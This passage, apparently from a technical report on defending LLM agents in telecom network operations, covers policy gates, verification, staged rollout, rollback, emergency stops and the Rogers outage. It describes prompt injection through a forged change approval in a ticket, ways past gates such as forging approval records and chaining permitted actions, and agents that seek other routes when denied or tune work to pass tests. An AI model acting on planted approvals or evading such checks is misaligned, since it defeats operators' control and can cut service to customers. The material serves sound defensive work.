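| Second pass by an LLM judge | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% | 84.58% |
| Static block on configuration changes | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 94.17% |
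| Policy gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.17% |

The prompt-level defences helped, but how much depended on the model. Marking the text cut unsafe actions to 1.25% for Llama but only to 48.75% for Qwen. The judge was not given the attacker's text, yet still let through 28.75% of the attacks on Qwen. It also had no access to the approval records, so it could not check whether a change was authorised.

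The remaining 5% under the static block consists of 12 cases in which the attacker wanted information about the network's topology. All 12 attacks worked because the block covered only the tool that changes configuration, so the agent could still use the topology tool. Protecting confidential data requires separate rules for sensitive reads.

The static block also stopped all 30 approved changes (10 scenarios on each of three models), while the gate allowed them all. In a further test without models, the gate accepted all 10 valid approvals and rejected all 90 that had at least one wrong, expired or missing detail.

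None of the 240 attacks got past the gate. This is unsurprising for the attempted configuration changes, because the gate required a valid approval record for each one and no attack had one. Those attacks could have succeeded only if the code had a bug, so the result confirms that the rule works as written. For attacks like those tested, the result is also statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.58%. The paper lists the conditions for configuration changes in detail but barely describes the rule that stopped the topology reads, so an operator would have to design that rule itself.

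The gate blocked 82.50% of the models' proposals and substituted a safe action, usually one that the scoring counted as useful, but it did not make the models harder to fool. A substitute such as fetching logs is a reasonable first step in most incidents, but it doesn't repair anything. An attacker who gets every proposal blocked could therefore still delay a repair.

Each test involved a single decision, so the tests did not cover cases where a harmless query returns hostile text that influences the next step. The tools were simulated, the scenarios were synthetic, and the models were small and are now old. A newer model would probably make fewer unsafe proposals, which would change the other rows more than the gate's. Most importantly, the tests relied on the assumption that nobody had tampered with the approval records.

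### The 40 cells with a false approval and a real one

Suppose the operator now gives the agent a tool that requests handover changes directly from the management system. At 18:10, the agent reads a ticket about the congested cells. An attacker has added a comment claiming that the duty manager has approved emergency change CR-2207, which lowers the handover threshold in all 40 cells to 3 decibels for three hours. The attacker has chosen the correct cells and a permitted value, so nothing in the request looks unusual. The agent treats the comment as genuine and requests the change.

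On another evening, an engineer has submitted CR-2190 for the same change before a concert, and a manager has approved it. The agent makes an almost identical request.

| Check | False approval in a ticket | Genuine change request |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent request handover changes? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the cells, value and duration permitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the change system hold an approved request with this number? | No record of CR-2207 | CR-2190 is approved |
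| Do the approved cells and value match the call? | Nothing to compare | Yes |
| Is the change within the approved time? | Nothing to compare | Yes, the window is 18:00 to 22:00 |
| Result | Refuse, fetch fresh telemetry and open a ticket | Allow once |

Only the lookup in the change system separates the two cases. If the attacker had cited the number of a real change at another site, the gate would have refused the request when it compared the cells. In the genuine case, if planted text led the agent to add a 41st cell, the gate would refuse the whole call. The security team should also receive an alert about CR-2207, since a nonexistent approval number is a good sign of an attack.

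An operator cannot file a change request in advance for an unexpected crowd. It can instead issue a standing approval, for example for thresholds between 3 and 6 decibels in specified cells on any evening, or have the gate wait for an engineer's approval. A standing approval is faster, but false load figures could then trigger a change that passes every check, because the gate checks whether a change is authorised, not whether it is technically right.

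### Two designs tested on radio networks

In the contract-based framework by Bimo and colleagues, the LLM only fills in a contract, and existing rApps and xApps do the rest. Each contract links to a baseline policy, which software can use to look for conflicts. In tests without an attacker, the framework translated 499 of 500 requests correctly.

The contract has no field for who approved the request, so an accurate translation of an impostor's request would pass. An operator still has to check authority separately.

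A demonstration on a simulated radio network revealed two further problems. An operator asked for 20% less throughput on one slice for ten minutes. Two minutes later, a request for a different slice replaced the first policy instead of running alongside it. The second problem was that the last resource limits stayed in force after each policy ended. An approval that expires after three hours is of little use if the setting it allowed remains, so the gate should require a separate action that restores the old value. The gate also has to check the limits within any policy it approves, because xApps apply the policy without returning to the gate.

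Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built *MobiLLM*, a system that responds to attacks on the radio network. One LLM agent analyses an alert, another matches it to a public catalogue of attacks on mobile networks, and a third plans a response using a small set of functions written by people. The LLM supplies values for these functions but cannot change their code. Ordinary software rejects malformed output, and a person must approve any configuration change. If the functions cannot carry out a response, the system passes the catalogue's advice to an engineer.

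The researchers tested MobiLLM with Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten attack samples from a laboratory network, running each five times. The correct catalogue entry was among the top three results 94% of the time, but the system called the correct tools only 64% of the time. In one successful case, it proposed removing settings that allowed unencrypted connections, waited for approval and then applied the change.

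The model never called the correct tools for an attack that exposes a subscriber's permanent identity. It recommended a protection that starts only after the phone authenticates, but the attack happens before then. The plan used permitted functions and could have passed a format check. Only an approver who knew the connection procedure well would have spotted the mistake. Wen and colleagues left defences against prompt injection and backdoors for future work.

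### Ways past the gate

The most direct way past a policy gate is to forge an approval record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that withholds project data until a vice-president approves its release. An LLM cannot get around this gate by rephrasing the request. However, the gate checks for a recorded event with a particular name that contains the word "approved", so anyone who could write such an event and link it to the request could open the gate.

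The approver's system should sign each approval record, and no agent should have credentials that let it write one. The person who requests a change should not be able to approve it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also ties each approval to an expiry time and a hash of the tool and its exact arguments, so nobody can reuse it for a different change.

An attacker could also corrupt the rules. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model's output, even during preparation. *NOMOS* instead uses an LLM to turn written policies into rules, which software checks before use. This saves engineers time, but a mistranslated or manipulated rule would apply to every decision. Engineers who use this method should review and sign each rule as they would a runbook.

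Writing rules by hand is also difficult. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people during the task. The sample was early and only 16 people wrote rules, but the result is a good reason to test a policy on past incidents before relying on it.

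Overly broad permissions let an agent do harm without breaking any rule. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their allowed workspace but did more than anyone had asked. The paper also notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. An agent that cannot change a threshold might try to get the same result through an A1 policy, so the gate has to cover both. *If Agents Were Angels* describes a design in which the system's owner sets the maximum permissions, and rules for a particular agent can narrow them but never widen them. Repeated refusals should suspend the agent's write access until someone has reviewed them.

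A sequence of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads it to copy raw invoice data into a report and then send the report to the approved auditor. Each step looks acceptable on its own. In a telecom network, an agent might lower a threshold by one decibel five times, or switch off spare cells one by one until none remain.

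Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect with the user's restrictions. They tested it on office tasks with agents running on two 8-billion-parameter models. Without blocking, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. Blocking reduced these counts to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

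The monitor normally detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. Three of the four researchers also worked on *NetInjectBench*, so the two sets of results are not independent.

A simpler defence is to limit total impact. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assigns each resource a share of a fixed limit and allows an action only if enough of the limit remains. Suppose the limit is 1 and each cell counts as 0.02. Changing 40 cells uses 0.8, so the agent and any agents it delegates work to can change only ten more. Software deducts the amount before each action starts, because otherwise two agents could both use the same remainder.

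A budget doesn't account for what else is happening in the network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes an agent for network operations, adds checks that there is enough spare capacity and that other work in progress would not make an action's effect worse. It blocks any action above a set impact and passes it to a person.

Conflicting policies create gaps even without an attacker. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that each maintain their own gate. When the organisation lowers a limit, two teams update their rules but the third does not, so one route keeps the old limit. The paper's remedy is to generate all three sets of rules from one source. This keeps the rules consistent, but copies any mistake in the source to every gate.

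TM Forum (2026) has started a project on a common policy language for governing telecom agents "without a human in the loop". Its announcement reports no tests. A shared language would make rules from different suppliers easier to compare, but the operator would still have to decide whether saving energy or relieving congestion takes priority in the 40 cells.

### Approvers who stop reading

When the gate passes a decision to a person, the protection depends on whether that person reads and understands the request. Hossain and colleagues asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

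| Information shown | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They were not network engineers, and they saw far more attacks than an engineer would, which may have kept them alert.

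Other evidence suggests that user approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who were asked for permission during a task approved 40.3% of the actions that exceeded it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid constant prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do.

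*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. At 33 seconds each, the median in Hossain and colleagues' study, 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours. An attacker could also create many harmless requests to tire the reviewer before sending a dangerous one. The paper's results come from modelling rather than a study of people, but the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

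An operator should therefore use ordinary code to decide as many cases as possible and save human approval for the few that need judgment. For the 40 cells, the approval screen should list the neighbouring cells that would take the extra load, mark any that serve a hospital, and show which evidence came from a customer's ticket. The system should take the cells and values from the agent's actual call, not from its summary.

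*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the right expertise, and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also advises against using reviewers who benefit from approving requests, such as an engineer whose targets depend on closing tickets quickly. The operator can occasionally insert a harmless test request that reviewers should refuse, to check whether they are still reading the requests.

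### Provoking the network into blocking its own customers

If security software automatically isolates any device that looks malicious, an attacker can also cut off a legitimate device by making it look malicious.

*Integrated LLM-Based Intrusion Detection with Secure Slicing xApp* (2025) describes an xApp that gives an LLM figures such as the number of packets sent and the number of connected devices. The LLM answers "Malicious" or "Legitimate", and another xApp acts on the answer. A one-word answer is fast and can't contain a harmful command, but a wrong one can still cause harm because the other xApp acts on it. An attacker who can make a customer's device send more traffic, or falsify its packet count, might get the device blocked. A crowd in the 40 cells could also get devices blocked by accident.

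Blocking by identifier is also risky. *From Description to Detection* uses an LLM to detect an attacker who reuses another subscriber's temporary identifier, and suggests that other xApps could isolate the malicious session. If those xApps block the identifier instead of the attacker's connection, they disconnect the victim, which is what the attacker wanted. MobiLLM's configuration changes require restarting the RAN, so an attacker who could trigger them repeatedly might cause outages. Requiring human approval makes such an attack harder, but all ten samples in the MobiLLM test were real attacks, so the results don't show how often the system would react to a false alarm.

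Limits on each action can contain the damage. Consider again the several hundred cameras that start sending data to an unfamiliar address. The gate might apply these rules:

- Slow the suspicious traffic before disconnecting any device.
- Isolate no more than 20 devices an hour without an engineer's approval.
- Never automatically isolate hospital equipment or block emergency calls.
- Require evidence from a second source that the suspected attacker cannot write to.
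- End each isolation after 15 minutes unless new evidence supports it.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets similar budgets for defending a simulated computer network. It limits how often the defender can restore a machine, which takes the machine offline for several minutes, and how often it can respond to false alarms. The limit of 50 restorations per simulation is meant to stress the system. According to the paper, real limits should reflect the operator's service targets and how many cases its analysts can review.

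An attacker may try to use up the budget with false alarms before starting the real attack. Separate budgets for each area and type of device make this harder, since false alarms about cameras would not use up the budget for protecting the core network. When a budget runs out, the system should call an engineer immediately and keep slowing suspicious traffic, because if it stopped responding, the attacker could continue unopposed until someone noticed.

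## Checking changes and reversing bad ones

A policy gate can confirm that a manager approved a lower handover threshold for the 40 cells, but the new threshold may still cause dropped calls, so the operator also needs technical checks. The table lists them in the usual order. The times are rough estimates, except the one for LLM agents, which comes from an experiment.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it misses | Time |
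|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The equipment can read the change, and each value has the right type and range | A permitted value in the wrong cell | Milliseconds |
| Formal verification | Chosen properties hold in a model of the network | Properties nobody chose; anything the model leaves out | Seconds to hours, depending on the network's size |
| Security compliance | The configuration meets the rules tested | Rules left out of the test; effects on performance | Milliseconds for ordinary code; one to two minutes for LLM agents |
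| Digital twin | The change worked in a simulated copy | Differences between the copy and the real network | Minutes to hours |
| Release to a few cells | No large harm appeared there during the trial | Small or rare harm; effects that need more cells | Minutes to hours |
| Wider rollout | The change has worked on each larger group so far | Conditions that have not yet occurred | Hours to days |

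An xApp acts within 10 milliseconds to a second, so only the schema check and simple compliance rules can run on each of its decisions. Engineers have to run the slower checks beforehand, on the A1 policy the xApp follows and the range of values it may use. When an LLM agent proposes a change lasting several hours, there is time to run more of the checks before applying it.

### Valid commands that produce the wrong behaviour

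A schema specifies the allowed type and range of each configuration value, so it would rule out a threshold of 300 decibels. But even when a router accepts a command, the network may not do what the operator wants. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on 480 tasks in emulated multi-router networks, over 3,840 runs. The agents could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics and wait for the network to settle. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

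One task was to steer traffic for certain addresses onto certain routes. The agent had to write a filter that matched the addresses, then adjust a routing cost on the right router, interface and direction. A mistake in any of these could send traffic the wrong way without producing an error message. Agents built on weaker models also failed in ways that had nothing to do with knowing the commands, such as departing from the task's specification, planning poorly, or giving up after unexpected feedback.

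Formal verification checks behaviour without running the network. Software builds a mathematical model from the configuration files and works out where traffic would go. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, used a verifier called Batfish to check four kinds of property:

- *Reachability*: traffic from a given router can reach a given destination.
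- *Isolation*: traffic from a given router cannot reach a given destination.
- *Waypointing*: traffic passes through a required router on the way.
- *Load balancing*: traffic divides across a required number of paths.

For a telecom operator, reachability might mean that every base station can reach the emergency-call servers, and isolation might mean that subscribers cannot reach the management systems.

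In one study, researchers recorded which properties held in a working network, introduced faults, and asked nine LLMs to repair the configuration. A good repair had to restore the broken properties without breaking any others. The best model fully resolved only 25% of the 231 test cases, which covered networks of 20 to 754 nodes, and the models often caused new violations while fixing old ones. An operator can check each change against recorded properties in the same way before applying it, but properties taken from its current network will include any mistakes already there.

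These results concern IP networks. Such a verifier could confirm that calls from the 40 cells have a route to the core, but it cannot predict how many calls will drop at a threshold of 3 decibels. Protogeros and colleagues also note that verifiers cover a limited set of protocols and can model complex behaviour inaccurately. More generally, Bilal and colleagues say that a sound check guarantees only the properties it models. It does not protect against stale data, a bug in the checker, or equipment that fails to carry out the change.

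The network must also stay safe while a change is under way. If an agent replaces a traffic filter by deleting the old one and then adding a new one, traffic passes unfiltered between the two commands. Checking only the configurations before and after would miss the gap, so the verifier should check each intermediate state too.

### Checking security rules with LLM agents

Checking security compliance means comparing a configuration with written requirements, such as those from 3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE. *Agentic AI for 6G* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that does this with LLM agents. A compliance agent reads a configuration file, retrieves relevant passages from the standards, lists violations and writes a corrected file. A reflection agent reviews this work and sends any mistakes back for correction until the two agents agree or reach a maximum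 number of rounds. In one version, a third agent writes the search queries.

The researchers tested it on four configuration files for the centralised unit of a base station, running each file three times. The document store held about 1,000 pages of standards, split into 6,400 passages.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with simple retrieval | Accuracy with a query agent | Time with a query agent |
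|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 25% | 75% | 54 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 17% | 83% | 110 seconds |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 33% | 67% | 126 seconds |

Simple retrieval made every model worse, probably because it added irrelevant passages. The query agent raised accuracy above the level without retrieval, but runs took 1.7 to 2.9 times as long. Each accuracy figure comes from only 12 assessments (four files, three runs each), so the difference between 67% and 83% is two assessments. Some assessments found a real violation but cited the wrong specification, which an engineer would notice only by checking the citation.

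The prompts also instructed the agents to judge only settings present in the file and never to fail it for missing protections, such as the encryption protocol TLS. A file with no encryption could therefore pass as compliant. Ordinary code can check for required settings in milliseconds, and an operator should run that check first. The LLM is more useful for requirements that engineers have not yet turned into code.

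If the two agents cannot agree, the design allows the system to keep the last configuration it verified as compliant and pass the case to a person. This is a sensible fallback, but if the same agents verified that configuration, they may both have missed a mistake in it.

### When a digital twin misleads

A digital twin can show what a change does once it is running. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), the test software builds a copy of the network from containers, which are isolated software environments, and applies the proposed configuration. It then checks that the interfaces work, neighbouring routers have connected and selected endpoints can reach each other. If a test fails, the software cleans up and rebuilds the copy, and the agent uses the test report to revise its proposal.

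An agent that revises its work until it passes may satisfy the tests without solving the problem. The operator should hide some tests from the agent, as Liu and colleagues did. A simulation also covers only the cases someone runs. According to *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025), simulation takes a lot of computing and lacks the formal guarantees of static verification.

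A twin can also give a wrong result because it is out of date. Suppose it last copied the network at 17:00, when the cells next to the 40-cell cluster had 40% of their capacity free. At 17:40, engineers take one radio carrier out of service for repairs, which removes most of that spare capacity. When the agent tests the lower threshold on the twin at 18:10, the neighbouring cells absorb the extra phones, but in the real network they would become congested.

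The twin cannot reveal false load data if it uses the same feed as the agent. In the earlier example, a cell reported 95% load while the router behind it measured traffic consistent with 30%. The twin would simulate the cell at 95%, and the proposed handovers would appear to relieve it, which would seem to confirm the agent's diagnosis. Repeating the simulation or making it more precise would give the same result.

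The operator should therefore test whether the twin can reproduce current network conditions before using it to make predictions. For the suspect cell, the twin would predict about three times the traffic that the router measures. Software should reject the test when the gap is too large or when the twin's data is older than a set limit. If engineers cannot tell which figure is right, they can run the simulation with each and proceed only if the change is safe in both cases.

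### A handover repair on a 5G testbed

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM's proposed change on real radio equipment. In an indoor testbed, a robot dog carrying a 5G camera walked between two cells. The researchers deliberately chose bad handover settings, so the robot's connection switched back and forth between the cells.

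The rApp collects mobility events and passes them to GPT-4.1 mini in batches, so a burst of events doesn't overwhelm the model. The model can request logs and current settings through restricted tools, but separate software controls whether another round starts and stops the process after about five rounds. The model then proposes new settings. Once an operator approves them, the surrounding software writes them to both cells over O1.

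In the published example, the model attributed the bouncing to overly sensitive settings. It recommended raising two signal margins from 2 to 4 decibels and the time a neighbouring cell must stay stronger from 100 to 320 milliseconds. Without the rApp, the video's frame rate fluctuated from about the 25th to the 60th second of the walk. It was visibly steadier in the run with the new settings.

The experiment shows that the whole process can work on live equipment. The researchers tested one fault, which they had created, and presented the improvement as a graph of frame rates without a count of handovers or a statistical test. The experiment doesn't show how often the rApp would misdiagnose a fault or propose a harmful change.

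The example also shows a gap in checking. The model recommended 4 decibels, 4 decibels and 320 milliseconds, but a screenshot of the completed update shows 6, 4 and 3. These may be codes for decibels and milliseconds, but Ngo and colleagues do not explain the difference. After a change, software should read the settings back from each cell, convert them to the units used in the operator's approved settings, and restore the old values if the new ones don't match what was approved.

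A successful write does not prove that the fault has gone. In the published dialogue, the rApp confirmed the update, predicted that handovers would stabilise, and stopped. A production system should keep the case open until new measurements confirm the prediction.

### Releasing the change to 5 of the 40 cells

A small live trial provides those measurements while limiting the harm. Suppose engineers lower the threshold from 6 to 3 decibels in 5 of the 40 cells and leave 5 similar cells unchanged for comparison. Normally 0.5% of calls drop, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1.0%. The number of calls needed in each group is approximately

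$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.005 and $p_2$ is 0.010. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for 5% significance, which means that the test reports a difference in 5% of trials where none exists. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a true rise of this size 80% of the time. The result is

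$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.014875}{0.000025} \approx 4{,}700$$

At 300 calls an hour per cell, five cells carry 1,500 calls an hour, so the trial takes just over three hours. The agent's proposed change would lower the threshold for only three hours, so it would expire before the trial ended. Engineers would have to run the trial on an earlier evening and use the result to support a standing approval.

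Larger increases show up much sooner.

| Dropped calls in the trial cells | Calls needed in each group | Time with 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,700 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 2% | About 860 | 35 minutes |
| 5% | About 200 | 8 minutes |

The operator can therefore set an early alarm that triggers a reversal within minutes of a severe failure, and continue the trial to look for smaller harm. It should plan these early checks in advance. If software applies a standard test at the 5% significance level ten times during the trial and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential tests correct for this.

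If the true drop rate is 1%, the trial causes about 23 extra dropped calls. Changing all 40 cells for three hours would cause about 180. Using more trial cells produces a result sooner but exposes more customers to the change.

The formula assumes calls are independent, but one faulty cell can drop many calls at once, so the operator needs more calls, and preferably more cells, than the formula gives. The comparison cells should also be some distance from the trial cells, because the change may also worsen service in a neighbouring cell that takes on extra phones, which would hide the harm.

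A small trial can also miss problems that occur only when adjacent cells share the new setting. At the border between a trial cell and an unchanged one, a phone moves out when the neighbour is 3 decibels stronger and returns when the trial cell is 6 decibels stronger. The difference between the two signals therefore has to change by 9 decibels for the phone to bounce back. If both cells use the new 3-decibel threshold, a change of 6 decibels is enough. Some of the five trial cells should therefore be next to each other, so that any bouncing can appear before the full rollout.

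If the trial succeeds, the operator might extend the change to 15 cells and then to all 40. Fifteen cells carry 4,500 calls an hour, so repeating the test takes about an hour. At each stage, engineers should also check the neighbouring cells and test during at least one busy period, because a threshold that works on a quiet evening may fail when the cells are busy.

These trials are far too slow to check individual xApp decisions. An xApp that acts once a second makes about 11,000 decisions in three hours. Engineers can use a trial to check whether its policy works on average, but they need fixed limits to prevent any single dangerous command. Security responses are also often needed in less than three hours, so engineers should test a small set in advance and make each one quick to undo.

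### Rollback and limits on change

Before a change begins, engineers should write down what will trigger a rollback, such as a drop rate above 2% for half an hour or any failed emergency call. Software outside the model then compares the measurements with these triggers, because a model that has already generated an argument for a change might generate reasons to discount evidence that the change failed.

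Some equipment can reverse a change on its own. A router can save its old configuration, apply the new one and start a timer. If nobody confirms the change before the timer runs out, the router restores the old configuration. This works even if the change has cut off the engineer's access. But an agent that confirms as soon as the router accepts the command would remove this protection, so the confirmation should depend on the follow-up measurements.

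A change is harder to reverse once later changes depend on it. Suppose one agent lowers a threshold, which moves phones from one cell to another, and an hour later a second agent switches off the cell they left. If software restores the threshold before switching that cell back on, it sends phones towards a cell that is off. The change system should record such dependencies and reverse the later change first. Software must also check that the old settings still suit the network, since an upgrade or failed site may have made them unsafe.

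Deciding that a change has succeeded requires evidence from every part of the network it affects. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) examines whether measurements taken after a change come from all the required domains, still describe the current network, and together justify calling the change complete. For the 40 cells, a good result from the RAN would not be enough if the transport links to the neighbouring cells were now congested.

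An agent shouldn't be able to make changes faster than the operator can check them. If a trial takes three hours and the agent starts a new one on the same cells every 20 minutes, the operator can't tell which change caused a problem. The change system can allow only one unverified change at a time per group of cells and cap the total number of cells under trial.

Agents can also undo each other's work. One agent moves phones from the 40 cells to their neighbours. Another, responsible for the neighbours, detects the rise in load there and sends the phones back. Both changes are within permitted limits, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Delayed measurements make the problem worse, because each agent may react to load that has already moved.

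Several rules reduce this oscillation.

- Give each setting one owner, and make other agents send requests to that owner.
- Use separate levels for starting and ending an action, such as 85% and 60% load.
- Wait for at least two new sets of measurements before changing the same setting again.
- Freeze a setting after it has changed direction three times in an hour, and call an engineer.

A single agent can also get stuck in a loop. Bilal and colleagues note that their planning procedure may never end if the model keeps producing empty or repeated plans without using up a budget or triggering a stop rule. Every attempt, including failed ones, should therefore count against a fixed limit. They also recommend stopping when required evidence is missing or observations repeatedly contradict each other.

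### Stopping an agent and returning to fixed rules

Shutting down the model doesn't necessarily stop its effects. It may already have scheduled a job, passed work to another agent, or sent an A1 policy that an xApp still applies. An emergency stop should follow this order:

1. Block all new write requests from the agent at the policy gate.
2. Revoke its credentials and those of any agents it has given work to. Controllers must check for revocation, because otherwise a stolen or copied credential keeps working until it expires.
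3. Cancel queued changes and withdraw the policies it created.
4. Compare the network with the last verified configuration, and let an engineer decide which changes to keep.
5. Save the agent's memory and logs for investigation before anyone restarts it.

The fourth step needs judgment because reversing everything at once can cause a new failure. If the agent has moved thousands of phones away from a damaged site, restoring the old settings would send them back.

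After the stop, the network should run on fixed rules that do not depend on the model. For the 40 cells, this could mean a threshold of 6 decibels and a conventional load-balancing program. Engineers need to keep these rules up to date and practise switching to them when nothing is wrong, because an unused fallback can become outdated. They also need to know how much the switch will reduce network performance, since staff may hesitate to stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously if they expect the network to slow down badly.

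### How Rogers lost the means of repair

On 8 July 2022, a configuration change shut down both the mobile and fixed networks of Rogers, a Canadian operator. More than 12 million customers lost service, and restoration took until the next morning. AI did not cause the outage. This account follows the official review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, published with some technical details removed.

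Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its IP core, the central routers that carried both mobile and fixed traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information passed on by a distribution router, which sits between the access network and the core. Without the filter, the core routers received more routes than they could hold in memory. The core began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 it could no longer carry traffic.

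Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk algorithm factored in earlier success, so after the first phases went well, it rated the deletion as low risk. Staff therefore did not have to test the deletion in a laboratory or get senior approval. The earlier success was weak evidence that the deletion was safe, because the deletion affected a different protection. An operator should base the risk rating on what a change could break, however well the agent's earlier changes went.

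Some of the checks described above might have missed the fault. A reachability check could have passed, because the extra routes pointed to real destinations and the routers failed from lack of memory. Changing one router first would probably not have contained the damage, because the core began to fail so soon after the first deletion. Xona Partners concluded that limiting how much routing data each core router accepted could have prevented the failure. Such a limit works whether the excess comes from an engineer, an agent or an attacker.

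The failure also kept engineers from connecting to the routers or reading their error logs, because they reached the management network through the same IP core. The operations centre had no backup link from another provider. Many staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators. Technicians had to travel to some sites to reach the equipment.

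Rogers had also made several changes that night. The incident team suspected two of them and first concentrated on reversing the wrong one. The team took about 14 hours to find the cause. Neither the core nor the distribution routers had automatic rollback set up, though Xona Partners could not tell whether it would have helped on the latter.

Emergency calls failed for many customers. The radio network was still running, so most phones did not switch to another operator's network. Rogers told the emergency-call network providers about the outage almost four hours after it began. When service returned, engineers limited how quickly phones could reconnect, because millions of simultaneous attempts could have overloaded the mobile core again.

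Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup links from other providers, limited routing data and added some automatic rollback. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, the CRTC accepts that these measures addressed the cause of the outage.

An operator that uses agents has more systems that engineers need to reach during a failure. The policy gate, saved configurations and rollback software may all be in a data centre that engineers normally reach through the operator's own core. At least one route to them should use separate equipment, another provider's connection and login systems that work during an outage. No agent should have permission to change that route. Engineers can test it in a planned exercise by disconnecting the operations centre from the core, then trying to stop an agent and restore a router using only the backup route.

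## Explaining decisions and keeping an auditable record

During the Rogers outage, the incident team suspected two recent changes and first reversed the wrong one. When agents make some of the changes, investigators have three questions to answer, each with its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Tool calls and their results, settings read back from the equipment, later telemetry |
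| Was it allowed to? | The policy in force, the approval record, the policy gate's result for each call |
| Why did it choose that action? | Tests that change one input and run the decision again |

An operator with intact logs can look up what happened and whether it was allowed. Finding out why the model chose an action requires an experiment, and the result is usually a probability. These questions need separate answers because an agent may have a sensible reason for a change nobody approved. A lack of explainability also affects adoption, and GSMA Intelligence's *Cybersecurity threats will raise the bar for future AI-Native Networks* lists it among the reasons operators hesitate over AI decisions.

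### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution suits predictive models with a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of congestion in a cell, and its average prediction is 30%. Shapley values divide the 50-point difference among the inputs, perhaps 35 points for current load, 10 for the time of day and 5 for the number of phones. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

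Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when it is given only the inputs in $S$. The formula averages how much the prediction changes when input $i$ is added to each possible combination of the others.

Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* describes using Shapley values to check an energy-saving agent, trained by reinforcement learning, before it was deployed in a customer's network. After deployment, engineers checked that the agent acted as expected by using a second method that summarises an agent's behaviour as plain-language rules. Ericsson doesn't say how many faults either method found. Attribution describes the model, not the network, so a false load figure would receive the same 35 points as a true one.

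A system-level trace follows a decision through all the software involved. Bilal and colleagues define an evidence trace as

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n))$$

where $\tau_i$ is a tool call with its arguments and $y_i$ is the output. For the 40 cells, one pair would hold the query for failed sites and its empty result. A reviewer can therefore see whether the agent looked for a failed site before it blamed a crowd. The definition leaves out the model's commentary, so the trace doesn't depend on how well the model describes its own work.

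A trace shows what the agent consulted, but not which item determined its decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. According to Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, an agent usually decides on a harmful action in one step and carries it out in another, and the best LLM judges pick the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark.

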